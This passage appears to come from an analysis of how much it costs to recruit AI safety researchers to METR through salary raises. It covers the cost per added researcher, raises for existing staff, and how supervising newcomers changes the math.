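| 90% | 10 | $3.0 million |

If 80 percent of recruits would have joined METR without the raise, each additional researcher costs $1.9 million a year including her usual METR salary, almost twice what the lab pays her. Giving the same raise to the 35 people already at METR would add $10.6 million a year without adding any researchers.

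An employer could save money by offering the raise only to candidates who show a rival offer from a lab, but candidates would learn to get one before applying.

The case for spending the money is stronger if the recruits supervise others. Suppose 20 additional senior researchers each take on three newcomers who could not otherwise have found a place. The same $30.3 million then brings in 80 people, at $379,000 each plus their ordinary salaries. The case is weaker if the 20 come from the labs' own safety teams, because the labs then lose safety researchers who may have been supervising newcomers there.
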